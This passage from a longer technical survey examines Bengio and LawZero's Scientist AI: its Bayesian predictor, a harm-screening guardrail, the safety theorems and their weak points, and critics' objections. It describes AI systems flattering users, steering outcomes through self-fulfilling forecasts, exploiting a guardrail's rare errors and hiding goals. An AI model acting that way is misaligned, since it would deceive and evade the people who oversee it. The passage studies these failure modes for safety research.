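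These measures don't require training to reach an equilibrium, and developers can test them on current models. But Irving warns that they could all fail for the same reason, such as models becoming too capable for people to notice their mistakes. He doesn't expect theory to prove safety either. He thinks it can at best provide theorems under plausible assumptions, which experiments then have to check. Reed (2026), introducing an interview with Irving recorded that June, writes that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work.

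## A predictor trained towards a Bayesian posterior: safety in the limit and before it

Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his Montreal nonprofit LawZero, trains a system to estimate how probable statements are. It never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, whereas training by debate rewards a system for persuading a judge. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that today's assistants learn to please their users, which leads to flattery and to goals that nobody intended. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that we can get safety if we can build honesty into AI.

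*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives two guarantees for this design. The first holds only in the limit of unlimited training. The second holds at every training step, but it depends on two numbers that nobody can currently calculate.

### The predictor and its guardrail

The design centres on a predictor that takes a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and returns a probability. Before training, software labels every record in the dataset either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as something that somebody said. For example, the dataset records as true that the Flat Earth Society claimed the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but the predictor still has to estimate the probability that the Earth does so. This labelling, called contextualization, should keep the predictor from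 imitating people, including their goals and lies. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm.

The training target is a Bayesian posterior $P_n$, formed by conditioning a prior $P_0$ over causal models of the world on a fixed dataset of $n$ records. The prior might favour short descriptions, as Solomonoff's predictor does. Nobody can calculate $P_n$ exactly, so a neural network $Q$ approximates it. The training loss is zero only if $Q$ gives the same answers as $P_n$.

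A guardrail then screens each answer before release. The predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm $H$ if the system releases the answer and if the system withholds it. The guardrail compares the two estimates on the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least $\alpha$. If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.1$ withholds it. The same guardrail can check the actions that another AI system proposes.

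### Safety in the limit

Let $a(Q)$ be the excess risk of deploying predictor $Q$ behind its guardrail. This is how much the whole deployment raises the log-odds of $H$, compared with never answering anything, and it counts as zero if the log-odds fall. The designers choose the highest excess risk they will accept, $A$. If $Q_t$ is the predictor after $t$ training steps, the limit result is

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} a(Q_t) = a(P_n) \le A .$$

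The guarded system thus becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. This follows almost directly from two assumptions.

One is that training converges to the posterior on the queries that come up in deployment. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the share of these queries on which $Q_t$ and $P_n$ differ by more than $\varepsilon$ must tend to zero. A loss with its only minimum at the posterior doesn't ensure this, because training can get stuck elsewhere. Even if training converges, $Q_t$ may be badly wrong on some queries at any finite step. An agent that has learned where the guardrail errs could exploit even rare mistakes.

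The other assumption, $a(P_n) \le A$, is that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be good enough. Checking each answer separately doesn't establish this. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a system could release 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01. If these increases add up, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that designers must check or assume this condition for each deployment.

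The predictor converges to the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset as computing power grows. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, more computing power can bring a network ever closer to Laplace's estimate of 0.667, but if the true chance is 0.7, only more tosses can correct the difference. Convergence to the truth as the dataset grows is a separate claim, which requires that the prior give some weight to a correct model and that the data be informative enough.

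This also affects what counts as safe, because the excess risk is a probability under $P_n$. If the dataset contains no sign that a chemical is toxic, a recipe for it may count as harmless under the posterior. A predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will then release the recipe, and it won't count as dangerous under the theory.

### A bound for every training step

Training might pass through dangerous predictors on its way to the posterior, and developers have to stop at some finite step. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second result. They call a predictor dangerous if its excess risk is above $A$, and sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Training starts from random weights, which gives a distribution over predictors before the first step.

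Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under this initial distribution. Let $C$ be a number such that, at every later step, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most $C$ times its initial value. Then for every step $t$,

$$P(Q_t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C\,R .$$

The proof is one line of algebra. The probability on the left is an average of the dangerous shares in the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band at step $t$. None of these shares exceeds $CR$, so their average doesn't either.

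The following numbers are invented, with $C = 1{,}000$:

| Training loss | Dangerous share at the start | Chance of being in this band at step $t$ | Highest possible dangerous share at step $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a billion | 10% | 1 in a million |
| Medium | 5 in a billion | 30% | 5 in a million |
| Low | 2 in a billion | 60% | 2 in a million |

Here $R$ is 5 in a billion, so the bound is 5 in a million. The weighted average of the last column is a little lower, 2.8 in a million. The bound depends only on how strongly training favours dangerous predictors over others with similar loss, so training can move from high loss to low loss without affecting it.

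The bound applies to a step chosen in advance. The chance that a run produces a dangerous predictor at least once in a million steps could be much higher, which matters if developers choose which version to deploy after looking at the whole run.

The theorem requires only that $C$ be finite, and bad training processes can meet that requirement. In the example, $C = 10^9$ always works, because it raises even the smallest share in the table to 100%. Even a process that deliberately selects dangerous predictors therefore meets it, and the theorem then gives a bound of 500%. To tell safe training from unsafe, one has to know how large $C$ and $R$ are.

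### Are the two factors small?

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and $H$ is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Such harm might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful turns for each user, or 10,000 wrong judgements. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

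A geometric version of the argument assumes, instead of independence, that a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension per query. Suppose there are a million queries, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. On average, 1% of the squared error falls on those 10,000. By the argument's formula, the probability that at least 2% falls on them is below about $10^{-849}$.

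But a neural network answers all queries with the same weights, so its errors are not independent. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 at some loss level has learned that flattery is harmless. That mistake could make it approve all 10,000 harmful turns, and $R$ would then be at least 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues consider such systematic misunderstandings dangerous but expect them to be rare, because they should conflict with other things the predictor has learned. They also warn that the geometric argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalizes.

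The argument that $C$ is small relies on how the predictor is trained. Nothing in the training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if they had unusually small gradients. This is plausible, but it doesn't give a numerical value for $C$.

Researchers can already measure some related quantities, such as the losses of many random initializations and training runs. They can also search for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Another test is whether gradients or the curvature of the loss predict danger among predictors with similar loss. A positive result would suggest that $C$ is large. Since the definition of danger uses the exact posterior, all these tests need a substitute for it. Low-loss bands are especially hard to study because random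 weights almost never give a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics.

### Useless predictors that meet the conditions

The ban on rewarding consequences has a formal version called consequence-invariance. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right each second, and the published probability of "right" becomes the true probability as long as it is between 25% and 75%. A forecaster can steer the marker to position +5 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Every forecast comes true at the stated rate, so checking accuracy wouldn't expose the steering.

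The steering forecaster would fail the test of consequence-invariance. The definition requires a predictor to give matching answers before and after any rearrangement of the future that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping left and right in this example. A predictor that gives 75% at position +1 must therefore give 25% at −1, but the steering forecaster gives 75% at both. The protection is incomplete, because steering towards position 0 is unchanged by the swap and is therefore allowed.

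The exact posterior is invariant, but so is a predictor that answers 50% to everything, as Bengio and colleagues note. A guardrail using this predictor would approve every action for any positive $\alpha$, because the predictor gives the same probability of harm whether or not the action goes ahead, so the predicted increase is always zero.

A half-trained predictor makes lopsided errors, so the safety argument requires the training process to be invariant, not each intermediate predictor. A process that never changes the initial weights meets this requirement with $C = 1$, the best possible value if any initial predictor is dangerous. A system that withholds every answer has zero excess risk, much like the filter in the section on prediction sets that returns only blank answers.

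Accuracy therefore needs a separate argument, and most of that argument depends on the convergence assumption from the limit result. If $Q_t$ converges to $P_n$ on deployment queries, unjustified confidence becomes rare. For instance, if the predictor gives a probability above 95% where the posterior gives one below 90%, the two differ by more than five points, and the share of such queries tends to zero. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the predictor will learn what the statements mean, and they support this assumption with informal arguments.

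The safety argument excludes harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and from people who misuse an honest predictor. It also leaves out deliberately manipulated data, adversarial queries, interactions between several predictors and the safety of agents built around a predictor. It doesn't cover a disaster that takes only one small error either, because the argument for a small $R$ needs many errors or very large ones.

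### An earlier bound on the true risk

Two years earlier, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had tried to bound the probability of harm under the true theory of the world, which the posterior may not yet have identified, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Suppose the posterior gives 99% to a theory on which an action is harmless and 1% to a theory on which it is certainly fatal. The average risk, which is the kind of estimate the 2026 guardrail uses, is 1%. A cautious guardrail would use the worst risk among the plausible theories, which is 100%.

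They assume a list of theories that includes the true one with a positive prior probability. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior almost surely concentrates on the truth. The cautious theory here is the one that maximizes

$$\text{posterior probability} \times \text{predicted probability of harm}.$$

After some number of observations $N$, this theory never predicts less harm than the true theory does. But $N$ is unknown, so this is a pure limit result.

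For dependent data, such as the experiences of an agent that acts in the world, the posterior need not concentrate on the truth. But with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability, from the first observation on. For example, with 1,024 theories of equal prior probability and $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior probability never falls below about one in 20,500.

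The guardrail can therefore rank the theories by posterior probability and shortlist each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\beta$ is below $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always on the shortlist, so the highest risk under any shortlisted theory is never below the true risk.

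It is hard to choose $\beta$ without knowing the prior probability of the true theory. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a prior of $2^{-1{,}000}$, the shortlist must include theories so improbable that some of them will predict disaster from almost any action. A guardrail that rejects every action also meets the guarantee, since 100% is always an upper bound on the risk. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit this overcaution as an open problem.

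Their experiment shows the trade-off. An agent chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the episode. With small $\beta$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\beta$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

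With large $\beta$, the estimated risk was still at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But the estimate was usually too low for actions with a 50% chance of an explosion. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions, for which underestimating the risk matters less.

### Objections and replies

Readers have mostly criticized the general design, not the theorem. In a comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, one reader objects that whether a model is a predictor or an agent depends on how people label its output. A model that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a player once someone treats its top-rated move as its choice. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on means of acting, goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes to limit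 the first two. The 2026 paper accepts that a system built around the predictor can be an agent. It puts any goals in separate code that people can inspect, but its theorem doesn't show that such a system is safe.

The podcast host Robert Wiblin likens the predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. But a weather forecast hardly affects the weather, while a forecast of a bank run can cause one. To address this, Bengio and colleagues say the predictor should treat its own published forecast as an outside intervention and estimate what would follow. If several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code chooses among them by explicit criteria, such as the lowest risk of harm. Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers to choose between versions of the predictor based on performance after deployment, since that would reward steering outcomes. Events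 after deployment may be added to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

Another objection is that a network trained only for accuracy might develop hidden goals, or contain information that its answers don't reveal. The design requires the predictor to assign probabilities to explanations written in plain language, so that people can inspect the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, because some of that information may be impossible to put into words. For hidden goals, they rely on the argument that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss, so their reply is only as strong as the case for a small $R$ and a small $C$.

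*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay, objects that the proposal doesn't adequately address the consequences of success. Other critics doubt that such a system could catch up with the leading models in time to matter. Cost is a real obstacle because the design requires training a predictor without starting from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data as a cheaper experiment. This could show whether the approach improves accuracy and safety in practice, but the safety argument wouldn't cover the resulting model.
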